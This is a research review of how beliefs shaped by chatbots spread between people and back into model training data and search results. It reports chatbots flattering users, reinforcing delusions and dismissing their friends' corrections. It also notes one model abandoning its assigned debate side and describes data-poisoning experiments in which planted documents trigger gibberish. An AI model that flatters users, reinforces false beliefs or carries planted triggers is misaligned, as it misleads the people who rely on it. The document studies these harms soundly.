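| Any of the four models, told to argue against the theory | −23.9 | +22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to argue for it | +8.8 | −5.5 |
| Grok 4, told to argue for it | +8.5 | no significant fall |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told to argue for it | +4.1 | no significant fall |
| GPT-5.2, told to argue for it | −20.8 | significant rise |

Claude, Grok and Gemini had moved belief by about 20 points on average in either direction, so a difference in persuasion doesn't explain the gap. None of their increases in sharing was statistically significant, although Claude's and Grok's were close (p = .057 and .061). If those two increases are real, about one person in twelve became willing to promote the theory in public, a small but not negligible effect.

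When the models argued their assigned side, arguing against the theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it. Costello and colleagues also report a 28-fold difference for the whole sample, which includes the conversations where GPT-5.2 switched sides.

They suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that language models don't face the social and reputational consequences that usually discourage people from deceiving others. A chatbot may therefore assert something that its user half believes but won't post.

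Changes in belief and in posting were only moderately correlated (r = .41 when the AI argued for the theory and .34 when it argued against it). Even among participants whose belief did not move towards the AI's side, the AI's arguments against the theory affected posts more than its arguments for it. Perhaps some of these participants still found the theory plausible but now knew what a critic would reply.

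The argument that correcting individual users is not enough assumes that people pass on corrections less readily than they passed on the belief. This experiment suggests the opposite, at least for public posts about conspiracy theories. But the people who heard the case against the theory had never told anyone it was true, so they had nothing to retract. Participants also wrote no new post after the debriefing, so the experiment doesn't show whether people whom an AI has misled and then corrected want to warn others.

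The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to put conspiracy theories online. They cite evidence that people's stated intentions to share are a fair guide to what they actually share. A bigger difficulty is that people may repeat everyday advice from a chatbot much more freely than they would post about a government plot. Recommending magnesium to a sister over lunch, for example, carries almost no risk to anyone's reputation.

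### A strategy that outlived the machines

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether something people learn from a machine can survive being taken up and repeated by several people in turn. They used a points game with 1,155 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. *Nature Communications* has since published the study under a new title, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026).

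Players made ten moves through a network of 12 linked nodes, and each link was worth between −50 and 400 points. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 first to reach the links worth 400, which could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. People tend to avoid early losses, so they rarely find this strategy by themselves.

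The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, which had learned the better strategy by trial and error. There were no machines in any later generation. From the second generation on, each participant

1. practised alone on two networks,
2. saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the generation before and chose one to learn from,
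3. watched that player's moves on four networks, repeating them and then trying each network alone, and
4. solved four new networks, from which the next generation could learn.

Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Every network was new to them, so copying a particular route was not enough.

Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used the strategy in every generation after the machines had gone. In the other six, at least one person in the second generation learned it, but it later died out.

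Five players picked at random from the eight in the first generation would include a machine 55 times in 56, and 90% of second-generation players chose to learn from one. By the last generation, every participant's line of teachers led back to a machine. This was also true in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so having such a line of teachers doesn't mean that the strategy the machine taught survived. Similarly, a cyclist may get an opinion on cramps from someone who got theirs from a chatbot, but end up with an opinion quite different from the chatbot's.

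The benefit may also have shrunk in generations further from the machines. In the second generation, participants in the mixed populations scored 405 points more than those in the all-human ones, and in the fifth they scored 229 more, although the margins of error overlap. In each generation, between 30% and 50% of participants in the mixed populations described the strategy of accepting losses when asked how they had played. The next generation did not see these descriptions, so people had worked out the strategy from the moves they saw.

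This is good evidence that a machine's influence can last among people after the machine is gone. But the strategy it taught was correct, and nobody tried to undo the machine's influence. The same selection would have worked against a bad strategy, because its users would have scored badly and attracted few learners.

### Why an earlier experiment found the opposite

Three years earlier, members of the same group had run a similar experiment in which the machine's contribution soon disappeared. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, used transmission chains, in which each player learns from the one before. There were 1,600 chains of eight players, with 177 participants each playing many rounds. In half of the chains, an algorithm took the second player's place. It tended to explore routes that began with a large loss,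 which people tended to avoid.

Each player watched a 15-second animation of the previous player's route, saw its score, and then had 15 seconds to enter a route through the same network. On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person right after the algorithm scored 30.8 points more than people in comparable positions in chains without an algorithm, about as much as players ordinarily improved over eight generations, at 3.9 points per generation. The next person's gain was 13.2 points and no longer statistically significant, and later players showed no sign of a gain.

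People seem to have dropped the algorithm's routes because the routes looked wrong. They copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person, adjusted for score. They didn't know which they were watching, so distrust of machines doesn't explain the difference. In the all-human chains, too, people copied fewer moves from routes with more large losses.

The chain design also made survival unlikely because each player had only one successor. This meant that m, the average number of people each believer convinces in the branching model, could not rise above 1. If each person had a 70% chance of keeping what they had seen, 24% of chains would still have it after four people and 6% after eight. In the later experiment, each player was shown as a candidate to an average of five of the eight people in the next generation. A player who had mastered the strategy could therefore teach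 several others, so the strategy could survive even if most learners failed.

The main change the researchers had in mind for the follow-up was to let participants choose whom to learn from. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, written while the follow-up was still in preparation, says participants would be able to learn from successful players because other research had found that complex strategies survive when people can do so. Simulations in the 2025 paper support this. Machines in the first generation raised later scores when simulated learners copied the best of five players, but made no lasting difference when learners copied a player at random.

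However, the two experiments differed in other ways. The researchers had tuned the 2022 algorithm to play about as well as a person, while the later machines played far better than people. Learners in the later experiment also practised on four networks with their chosen teacher, while those in the 2022 experiment saw only one short animation. No experiment with people has varied these features one at a time.

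### Whether opinions have a score

The 2025 paper proposes three conditions for a machine's discovery to last in a human population. The discovery must be hard for people to make on their own, they must be able to learn it and teach it to others, and its advantage must be easy to see. Pilot experiments showed that the range of suitable strategies can be narrow. People found simple strategies without any machine, and they couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves.

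Advice about magnesium easily meets the condition about teaching, since it fits in one sentence. It probably fails the condition about discovery, because plenty of people recommended supplements before chatbots existed, and the man's sister might have heard about the tablets anyway. Brinkmann and colleagues note that most AI systems in use don't convey strategies entirely alien to human culture. If a belief would have been nearly as common without the chatbot, then the chatbot caused little of its spread, and there is little to undo.

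The condition about visible advantage is the hardest for opinions to meet. In the game, everyone could compare average scores before choosing a teacher. Views on immigration have no such score. For magnesium, people can check whether their cramps stop, but cramps come and go by themselves, so a useless tablet can seem to work. People then have to judge by other signs, such as how confident someone sounds or how many others agree. A chatbot can make its user sound confident by supplying reasons to repeat, and it can increase the number of people who agree by convincing the sister's colleague as well as her brother.

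These signs may be enough to get a belief adopted once, but older research that Brinkmann and colleagues reviewed in 2022 makes it doubtful that they can sustain it over several retellings. When no version of a story, drawing or norm has a practical advantage, chains of people passing it on tend to converge on a version that reflects what people find natural, wherever the chains start. In an experiment that Jacobs and Campbell published in 1961, people working with the researchers planted implausible estimates in a group, but their influence soon faded as others replaced them.

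An odd belief from a chatbot would then disappear after a few retellings. A belief that fits people's existing intuitions would survive, but partly because they were already inclined to accept it. Neither outcome fits the idea that chatbots permanently change a population's beliefs through conversation alone.

That conclusion holds only if the chatbot takes part only at the start, as the machines did in both experiments. In a simulation in the 2022 paper, algorithms that reappeared at random points in the chain had a lasting effect. The board game Go may be a real example. Since 2017, when strong Go programs became publicly available, human players' moves have become much more like the programs' moves. But professionals train with these programs every day, so nobody knows how long they would keep playing this way without them. The man's sister may also have her own chatbot, and if it too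 recommends magnesium, the belief can reach her without being retold.

### A model among the people one follows

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) kept the language model present throughout. They ran live online sessions of 10 to 28 people, with 1,265 participants in total, around the 2024 US presidential election. In each of three rounds, participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and gave a reason. The statements were about immigration, inflation, overpopulation, and fuel and oil, and two out of three were false.

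The control group then saw answers from three other people, while the treatment group saw answers from two people and a message from a bot built on GPT-4o mini. The researchers had told the bot whether the statement was true, and it tailored its argument to the news sources and style of reasoning that another program predicted the participant would prefer. Everyone could then revise their rating and choose three of six accounts to follow in the next round.

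Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 points without it. About 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, and 54% of those people followed it in all three rounds. Many followed it even though they suspected it was a bot. Afterwards, 51% of the treatment group thought they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% of the control group.

Proma and colleagues also conclude that the bot led people to follow more accurate humans. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the accounts that people followed averaged 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group. But these averages exclude the most accurate account each participant followed, which was the bot for anyone who followed it and the best of three people for a control participant. Suppose a control participant followed people who scored 1, 2 and 3. Excluding the best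 one raises the average from 2 to 2.5. If a treatment participant followed the bot and two people who averaged 2, excluding the bot would leave an average of 2. The exclusion alone can therefore produce a gap of about the observed size, even if both participants chose equally accurate people.

Also, everyone in the treatment sessions had a bot, so the people they could follow may already have become more accurate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will adopt and keep following an accurate model, but much weaker evidence that this changed whom else they trusted.

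Because everyone had a bot, the experiment also can't measure second-hand influence. If only half of the people in each session had been given one, the researchers could have checked whether the others became more accurate just by reading the bot users' posts. The study is mostly evidence about correction, because it shows that most people will voluntarily accept a steady outside source like those in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Proma and colleagues warn that the same set-up with a malicious bot could spread falsehoods.

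### How far teaching spreads between neighbours

The best benchmark for how far people pass on what they are taught when no machine is involved is a field experiment in Honduras. In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) mapped who knew whom among 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages. Some households received a 22-month course of health education. The researchers randomly varied the fraction of households that received it and the method of choosing them, then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices.

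The effects reached friends of friends of the households that took the course. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and outcomes that were easier to adopt spread further. A belief shaped by AI might follow the same pattern, in which case more of the man's acquaintances would come to think that magnesium helps than would buy the tablets.

If everyone has ten acquaintances and these circles don't overlap, 10 people are one step from the man and 90 are two steps away. That is 100 people, but he can speak to the first ten himself and ask them to tell the rest, so the spread would be much easier to correct if it stopped at two steps than if it continued through strangers. However, an effect at three steps could exist and be too small to detect, and isolated villages lack the online posts that carry a claim beyond people's acquaintances.

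The course also involved twenty-two months of teaching, far more than one conversation with a chatbot. People taught for that long had many chances to repeat what they learned and were unlikely to forget it within a month, as many participants in the persuasion experiments did. Beliefs from a single chat would probably spread less far, while daily use of a chatbot would be closer to the course.

A method used in some of the villages could also help spread corrections. In friendship nomination, randomly chosen people name a friend, and the friend's household receives the course. Well-connected people are more likely to be named. Airoldi and Christakis found that this method required teaching fewer households than random choice did to reach the same uptake across a village. A health service could use it to spread a correction about magnesium without knowing who held the belief or who had talked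 to a chatbot. Some people who learn that the tablets don't work will still go on taking them.

### Chains that begin with a persuasive machine

The most direct test of how AI-shaped beliefs spread would be a transmission chain in which one person talks with a persuasive chatbot and then explains the issue to a second person, who explains it to a third, and so on. No such experiment with people seems to have been published, though one may well exist or be under way. The closest experiments either don't test persuasion or don't use human participants.

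*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, released in October 2026, mixes people and AI in the same chains. It examines how the division of work between them changes a piece of creative writing, so it doesn't measure what anyone believes.

Other researchers have built chains entirely out of language models. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated a text back and forth between English and other languages, and the information in it became more distorted as the chain grew longer. Adding languages or models often made the distortion worse. So models don't always preserve a claim when they pass it on, even though they can copy text perfectly.

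In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), some people read an original text and others read a version that AI had rewritten 100 times in succession. The rewritten versions seemed more polished and credible, but conveyed facts less well, covered fewer points of view and had less emotional force. This finding matters more for AI-written text that is fed back into AI systems than for conversations between relatives. A person who retells an argument from memory usually makes it less polished, which might warn the listener that something is missing. Readers of the AI rewrites get no such warning because the text seems more polished than the original.

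A chain of people could also test whether correcting one person undoes the spread. After the first person had explained the issue to the second, the researchers would correct the first person in half of the chains and let them send one more message. If the last people in those chains held the same beliefs as the last people in chains without any AI, correcting the first person would have been enough. Each person should explain the issue to several others, because a belief passed to only one person at a time is likely to die out whether or not anyone corrects it.

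The researchers could avoid debriefing everyone in the chain by starting with a true but little-known claim, but the experiment would then show only how far true claims spread.

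## Surveys and field observation of AI-shaped talk and posts

No survey seems to have asked people directly how often they repeat, forward or post a chatbot's answer, or whether they say where they got it, though one may exist. The closest figures measure how many people use chatbots, and so might have an answer to pass on, but not how many pass one on. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. About four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information, 13% to get news, and a quarter or less for medical advice or for diet and fitness information.

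People probably keep some of what they discuss with chatbots to themselves. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of people who use AI said they had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The company questioned 1,944 American adults through an online panel in June 2026, according to CyberInsider. DuckDuckGo markets its products on privacy and runs a chatbot service, so it has an interest in the result. The question also covered only what people told the chatbot, not whether they repeated its answers to others. For example, a man who hides his cramps from his doctor may still recommend magnesium to other cyclists because a chatbot suggested it.

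Even a well-worded survey would depend on people's memory of where they heard something, which Greene and Murphy found unreliable. Asking about a single recent occasion would help. A survey could ask people how many others they told the last time they looked something up with a chatbot, and whether they mentioned the chatbot.

The answers would help estimate m, the average number of people each believer convinces. Suppose four in ten users tell two people each, and a fifth of those listeners are convinced. Then m is 0.4 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.16, and if it stays that low further along the chain, correcting the users would reach 84% of everyone who took up the belief. If every user tells five people and convinces two of them, m is 2 and correcting users achieves very little. A survey could cheaply measure how many people users tell, but measuring how many they convince is harder because researchers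 would have to question the listeners too.

### Following a word into speech

A distinctive word can show an AI's influence even when speakers don't know where they picked it up. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people do. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for such words in speech. They chose speech because a writer can paste in a chatbot's sentence without adopting its vocabulary, while someone speaking spontaneously has to supply the words.

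To find the words ChatGPT favoured, the researchers compared human-written texts with versions that GPT models had edited. They then examined 824,634 podcast episodes, about 737,000 hours of conversation, after using a classifier to screen out scripted speech. For each word, they calculated the share of episodes containing it each month and compared this with a synthetic control, an estimate of what the share would have been without ChatGPT. The control was a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers matched words on past use rather than meaning, because ChatGPT might also have changed the use of synonyms such as "explore".

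The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | End of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is well established (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%), but the rise in education podcasts could be due to chance (p = .06). In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and 8 less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, the rise disappeared.

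In another experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. A short conversation with an AI can therefore change the words people use, at least for a few minutes.

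The podcasts can't show whether a speaker got "delve" from ChatGPT or from a colleague who uses ChatGPT, but they are more informative about reversal. Measuring reversal across a population requires a comparison, which the synthetic control provides for "delve" and which nobody has for beliefs. By that measure, use of "delve" had fallen back to its old level and then below it within about three years of ChatGPT's release, without anyone identifying the people who had picked it up.

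Use of "delve" began to decline around mid-2024, when OpenAI made GPT-4o available for free and more people were coming to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. A change of model could explain a return to the old level, but not a fall below it. People may have started to avoid the word, including some who had never adopted it from ChatGPT. That would explain why the fall was largest in the sample of all subjects, where the rise had been small. But use of the comparison words may also have changed over such a long period. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still more common than expected, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

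### Why a word is a poor stand-in for a belief

Grisold and Schneider cite the podcast study and later work by Kousha and Thelwall among the signs that AI influences whole societies, and then move on to collective opinion. Changes in word use are not enough to support that step, because two people who disagree about magnesium can both use the word "delve".

Users are also likely to see the words that a chatbot uses often more times than any one of its claims. A regular user may see the same word hundreds of times in answers on unrelated topics, but ask about cramps only once. Listeners are less likely to object to a word like "meticulous" than to a claim about a supplement. For both reasons, words should spread more easily than beliefs. They may also be easier to drop, because people can stop saying "delve" without admitting a mistake.

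A belief could also have come from ChatGPT even if the person sharing it uses none of ChatGPT's vocabulary. The man, for example, can tell his sister about magnesium entirely in his own words.

Researchers could apply the same method to claims. For example, they could count the podcasts or forum posts that recommend magnesium for cramps and compare that count with counts for remedies that chatbots seldom mention. This would be harder than counting words, because a program would have to distinguish recommendations from warnings, and advertising or a new medical trial could change the number of recommendations at the same time.

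### What nineteen people's chat logs contain

Chat logs show beliefs forming in real use. The most detailed logs come from people who developed delusions while using a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages donated by 19 users or their families, with many of the messages coming through a support group called the Human Line Project. A language model checked each message against 28 codes, such as the user expressing a delusion or the chatbot claiming to be sentient.

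None of the codes records whether a user told someone else about the belief, or whether the chatbot urged them to, and the case summaries contain only hints. Two of the 19 participants felt a need to report their discoveries to authorities. One of them, convinced they had found a way to see into the future, decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot responded with flattery. Another participant tried to found a church. In 3.6% of their messages, the chatbots claimed that other people admired the user or would come to, and one predicted interviews and job offers. Such claims could make going public more attractive, even though they aren't instructions to do so.

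One user showed the chatbot other people's objections to the belief, in articles and accounts from the user's own contacts. The chatbot dismissed the objections and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A correction from friends can therefore fail because the person takes it back to the chatbot for a second opinion.

Beliefs like these may not spread far. If someone claims to have invented faster-than-light travel, their friends are more likely to worry than to agree. But some mystical ideas from chatbots have gained followers online, as in the loose movement known as Spiralism.

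Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed nearly the same data, 390,447 messages from 19 people, to find out who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence shrinks with every turn:

influence after n turns = β × e^(−λn)

β is the initial strength and λ is the rate of decay, so the half-life is 0.69/λ turns. A turn is one message from whoever is being influenced. Strength is in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column shows how much influence had built up on average across the conversations.

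| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The chatbot's influence on the person lasted longer than the person's influence on the chatbot. After three turns of conversation, about 8% of the influence of a chatbot message remained, compared with about 1% for a message from the person. These figures track influence over turns, not days, so they can't support the idea that a chatbot's effect on beliefs lasts for months. Influence built up because new delusional messages kept arriving before the effect of the old ones had gone.

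The strongest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This suggests that starting a new conversation without the old text might interrupt a delusion, although Mehta and colleagues did not test this. Some users in the logs worked against such a break. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted that text into many new conversations and kept revising it. This is a very small-scale example of re-entry, in which one person carried AI-written text back to the AI by hand.

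The model fitted the data clearly worse when it assumed that the chatbot had no influence on the person. But the researchers could only observe the order of the messages, and an unrecorded cause, such as a sleepless week, could have affected both sides of the conversation. Most human raters also disagreed with the program's label on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional.

People seldom join a support group for those harmed by chatbots while they still believe what the chatbot told them, so many of those who donated logs had presumably changed their minds. This suggests that even extreme beliefs can be reversed in individuals. People who still believe, and who may still be telling others, are the least likely to donate their logs.

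### Claude users who acted on what they read

A much larger study comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer service. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads users to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

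About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In a summary of about 50 of these cases, users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The summary doesn't include how many users prepared an announcement or whether anyone published one.

In a further 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, users had acted on Claude's guidance in a way they regretted. Typically they had sent a family member, romantic interest or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or coached. One reaction was "I regretted it instantly". These are among the few documented cases in which AI-written text reached a second person through a user. The recipient got the AI's wording rather than a version retold from memory, and may not have known that an AI was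 involved.

The 0.018%, though, includes only cases in which someone sent a drafted message and told Claude they regretted it, so it misses any regret that went unreported. People must send far more AI-drafted messages than that, and most of those messages probably do no harm.

Sharma and colleagues consider both rates likely to be lower bounds, for similar reasons. But classifier errors could also have inflated the rates. The classifier checked for action on distorted beliefs only in conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion, roughly 0.5% of the total according to Anthropic's summary of the study. If it wrongly flagged one in twenty of those, about half of the 0.048% would be false positives.

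The distorted beliefs most often concerned what another person thought or felt, for instance that a partner was a narcissist. Such a belief may spread among friends, but few people outside the group would care about it. A health agency can publicly correct the false claim that magnesium helps with cramps, but a belief about someone's partner has to be corrected by someone who knows the people involved.

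User feedback is unlikely to reveal these errors. Anthropic found that people who had acted on a distorted belief still rated their conversations favourably, while those who regretted sending a message rated theirs worse than average. A company that relies on complaints will therefore learn about regretted messages sooner than about false beliefs.

### After the chat closes

The log studies have no control group. Some of the 19 people might have developed delusions without a chatbot, and some Claude users would have sent an angry message anyway. A developer could learn more by randomly giving users either the usual answer or one that states its sources and uncertainty, then asking both groups a month later what they believed and whom they had told. This would carry little risk with an everyday subject such as cramps.

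The users also differ from the general public. The 19 came forward because they had suffered harm, and about 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development. Outside researchers have few alternatives to these data. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often analyse chats to answer their own questions, and that public collections of chats lean towards casual use. It has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies on Claude data.

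Such a study could use a classifier to count how often users write that they told a friend the chatbot's answer or posted it online, which the existing studies left out. Users sometimes return to a chat to report what happened, as the people who regretted their messages did. Moore and colleagues have published their annotation tool, and adding a code for these reports would take little work. The count would still miss people who pass an answer on without mentioning it to the chatbot.

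## Measurements of AI-written text on the web and in training data

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages on the public web contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, up from close to zero before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the public web since 2008. Developers train many language models on filtered versions of this archive.

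Other measurements range from 10% to 50%, partly because they count different pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) uses 10,000 randomly selected English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles dated between January 2020 and March 2026.

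| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% after correcting for errors | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 4.5% of English-only pages, 28.5% of bilingual pages (Open Pangram) | About 28% in English, 64% in other languages (Open Pangram) |
| Pew Research Center | English, July 2026 | 10% | Open Pangram | About 1% | No estimate |
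| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% mostly written by AI | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 1.4% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 2% |

For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues' estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure, although both teams used Open Pangram on snapshots a month apart. Part of the gap comes from correcting for the detector's errors:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

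Pew flagged 10% of pages, which becomes about 13% after correcting for a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity (the share of AI text that the detector catches) of 72%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the archive. If nearly all the AI text is on the pages they kept, 13% becomes 22%. The rest of the gap may come from how each team extracted the text and where it set the detector's cut-off. Pew's cut-off seems to have been stricter, since it flagged fewer pages from before ChatGPT.

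Newly published pages are more likely to contain AI text than pages on the web as a whole. Pew found signs of AI in 35% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). The Decoder reports a similar result from researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive. Using the Pangram v3 detector, they found that about 35% of new English-language websites were fully or partly AI-written by mid-2025.

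Graphite's share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Over much the same period, the share in Visokay and colleagues' estimates rose by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. A constant share among new pages can't by itself explain that acceleration, because the overall share would rise more slowly as it approached 50%. Either new pages are replacing old ones faster, or AI text is spreading on pages that aren't articles, such as shop and small-business pages.

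AI-written text is less common on the web's best-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group and 27.5% in the bottom group. On .gov and .edu sites, the share was about 6%. A health agency's page on leg cramps is therefore much less likely to contain AI text than a small magnesium shop's page.

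### Posts, encyclopedia articles and papers

AI text seems to be rarer in forum comments, but the evidence is poor. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined comments in 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which scores text by how predictable its words are, and counted only comments it rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. The overall share was marginal. The highest monthly share in any community was 8.5%, among teenagers in February 2023.

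La Cava and colleagues considered only comments of at least 250 tokens, about a quarter of the total, to keep false positives rare. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts and comments from 2024–25 got almost the same detector scores as those from 2021–22. But that study's main detector, also Fast-DetectGPT, doesn't reliably recognise machine-written comments, so the similar scores can't show that such comments were rare.

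The available figures for Wikipedia mainly cover students. Wiki Education, which supports university courses where students edit the encyclopedia, ran the detector Pangram on 3,078 new articles written through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. In a later count of everything students added, including drafts, the flagged share peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. Wiki Education has no good way to estimate how much AI text Pangram misses.

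The share is high in computer science papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. Pangram flagged 23.3% of ordinary research papers and 43.3% of reviews from 2025, up from 2.7% and 7.4% in 2023. It flagged none of the tested papers from 2020 to 2022. A second method, based on how often certain adjectives occur, wrongly flagged as many as 13.1% of older reviews. After correction for false positives, its estimates for 2025 were 18.9% of ordinary papers and 28.2% of reviews. Researchers may use AI to polish an abstract without using it to produce the findings.

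### What detectors can't find

None of these figures measures how common AI-shaped beliefs are. If the man with the leg cramps types his recommendation himself, even a perfect detector would classify the post as human-written, although the advice came from a chatbot. A detector may also flag a post by a cyclist who has taken magnesium since the 1990s because she asked a chatbot to tidy up her wording, even though her belief didn't come from AI.

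The share of text that passes on AI-shaped beliefs could therefore be higher or lower than the share of AI-written text. The share of AI-written text indicates how much text could return to a model as training data without anyone believing it first. For example, a shop owner can publish 200 chatbot-written product pages without reading them.

### From a forum post to a trained model

A post has to get through several stages before it can affect a model's answers. First, a crawler has to find it. Common Crawl takes a snapshot roughly once a month, but it doesn't capture every page and mostly misses sites that require a login. If the cyclists' forum is open only to members, Common Crawl probably won't capture the man's post.

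Developers then filter the pages, typically by removing menus and other boilerplate, sorting pages by language, and discarding very short or garbled ones. They often also score the writing quality with a classifier. In none of these steps do they check whether a page's claims are true, such as whether magnesium helps with cramps. A fluent AI-written article may get through more easily than the man's hurried post.

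Next, developers remove duplicates, usually with programs that look for identical passages or pages that share a large proportion of their word sequences. If 40 websites copy the same article, the developer may keep only one. But if 40 people ask a chatbot about cramps and each posts a differently worded version of its answer, all 40 posts can remain in the data because the program compares wording, not claims.

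Finally, the developer decides how much of each source to use and trains the model. Some sources may appear several times in the training text and others only in part, so a change in the web's share of AI text doesn't carry over directly to models. Visokay and colleagues likewise note that the archive's effect depends on how developers weight it.

### One origin that looks like many

Suppose a reader is undecided about whether magnesium works, and thinks an honest, independent page is three times as likely to recommend it if it works as if it doesn't. After one page that recommends it, the odds that it works are 3 to 1. After five independent pages that do, they are 3⁵, or 243, to 1. But if all five pages are based on one chatbot's answer, the odds should still be 3 to 1. A reader who treats those pages as independent will be over 99% confident when the evidence justifies only 75%.

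Repetition also affects language models, though they do no such calculation during training. Researchers who counted documents in pretraining data found that models answer factual questions more accurately when more documents link the question's subject to its answer. When they retrained a model without the relevant documents, it did worse on those questions, so the documents were at least partly responsible for the accuracy. The research covered true answers, but there is no obvious reason false ones should be harder to learn.

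The number of documents needed to change a model's output depends on what else the training data contain. In experiments on data poisoning, in which researchers deliberately plant text in training data, a few hundred documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The rest of the data contained no examples of how to respond to that phrase. By contrast, people have argued about magnesium online for decades, so a few hundred forum posts would join a large body of existing text. AI-shaped beliefs therefore have a better chance of influencing models on obscure subjects. Other content also mattered in Yu and colleagues' simulations of search, where extra fabricators made much less difference than a single article refuting the claim.

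### The faster route through search

A chatbot that searches the web can use a new page in its answers without being trained on it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how many of the pages chatbots cite are AI-written. They put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The political and health questions came from real users, and one group of health questions was about supplements. They then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written.

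This is good evidence that AI text gets back into chatbots' answers through search. It doesn't show that the cited pages were wrong or that the answers would have been different without them. Pangram also can't identify human-written pages whose authors got their information from a chatbot, so the 16% figure leaves out chatbot information that returns through those pages.

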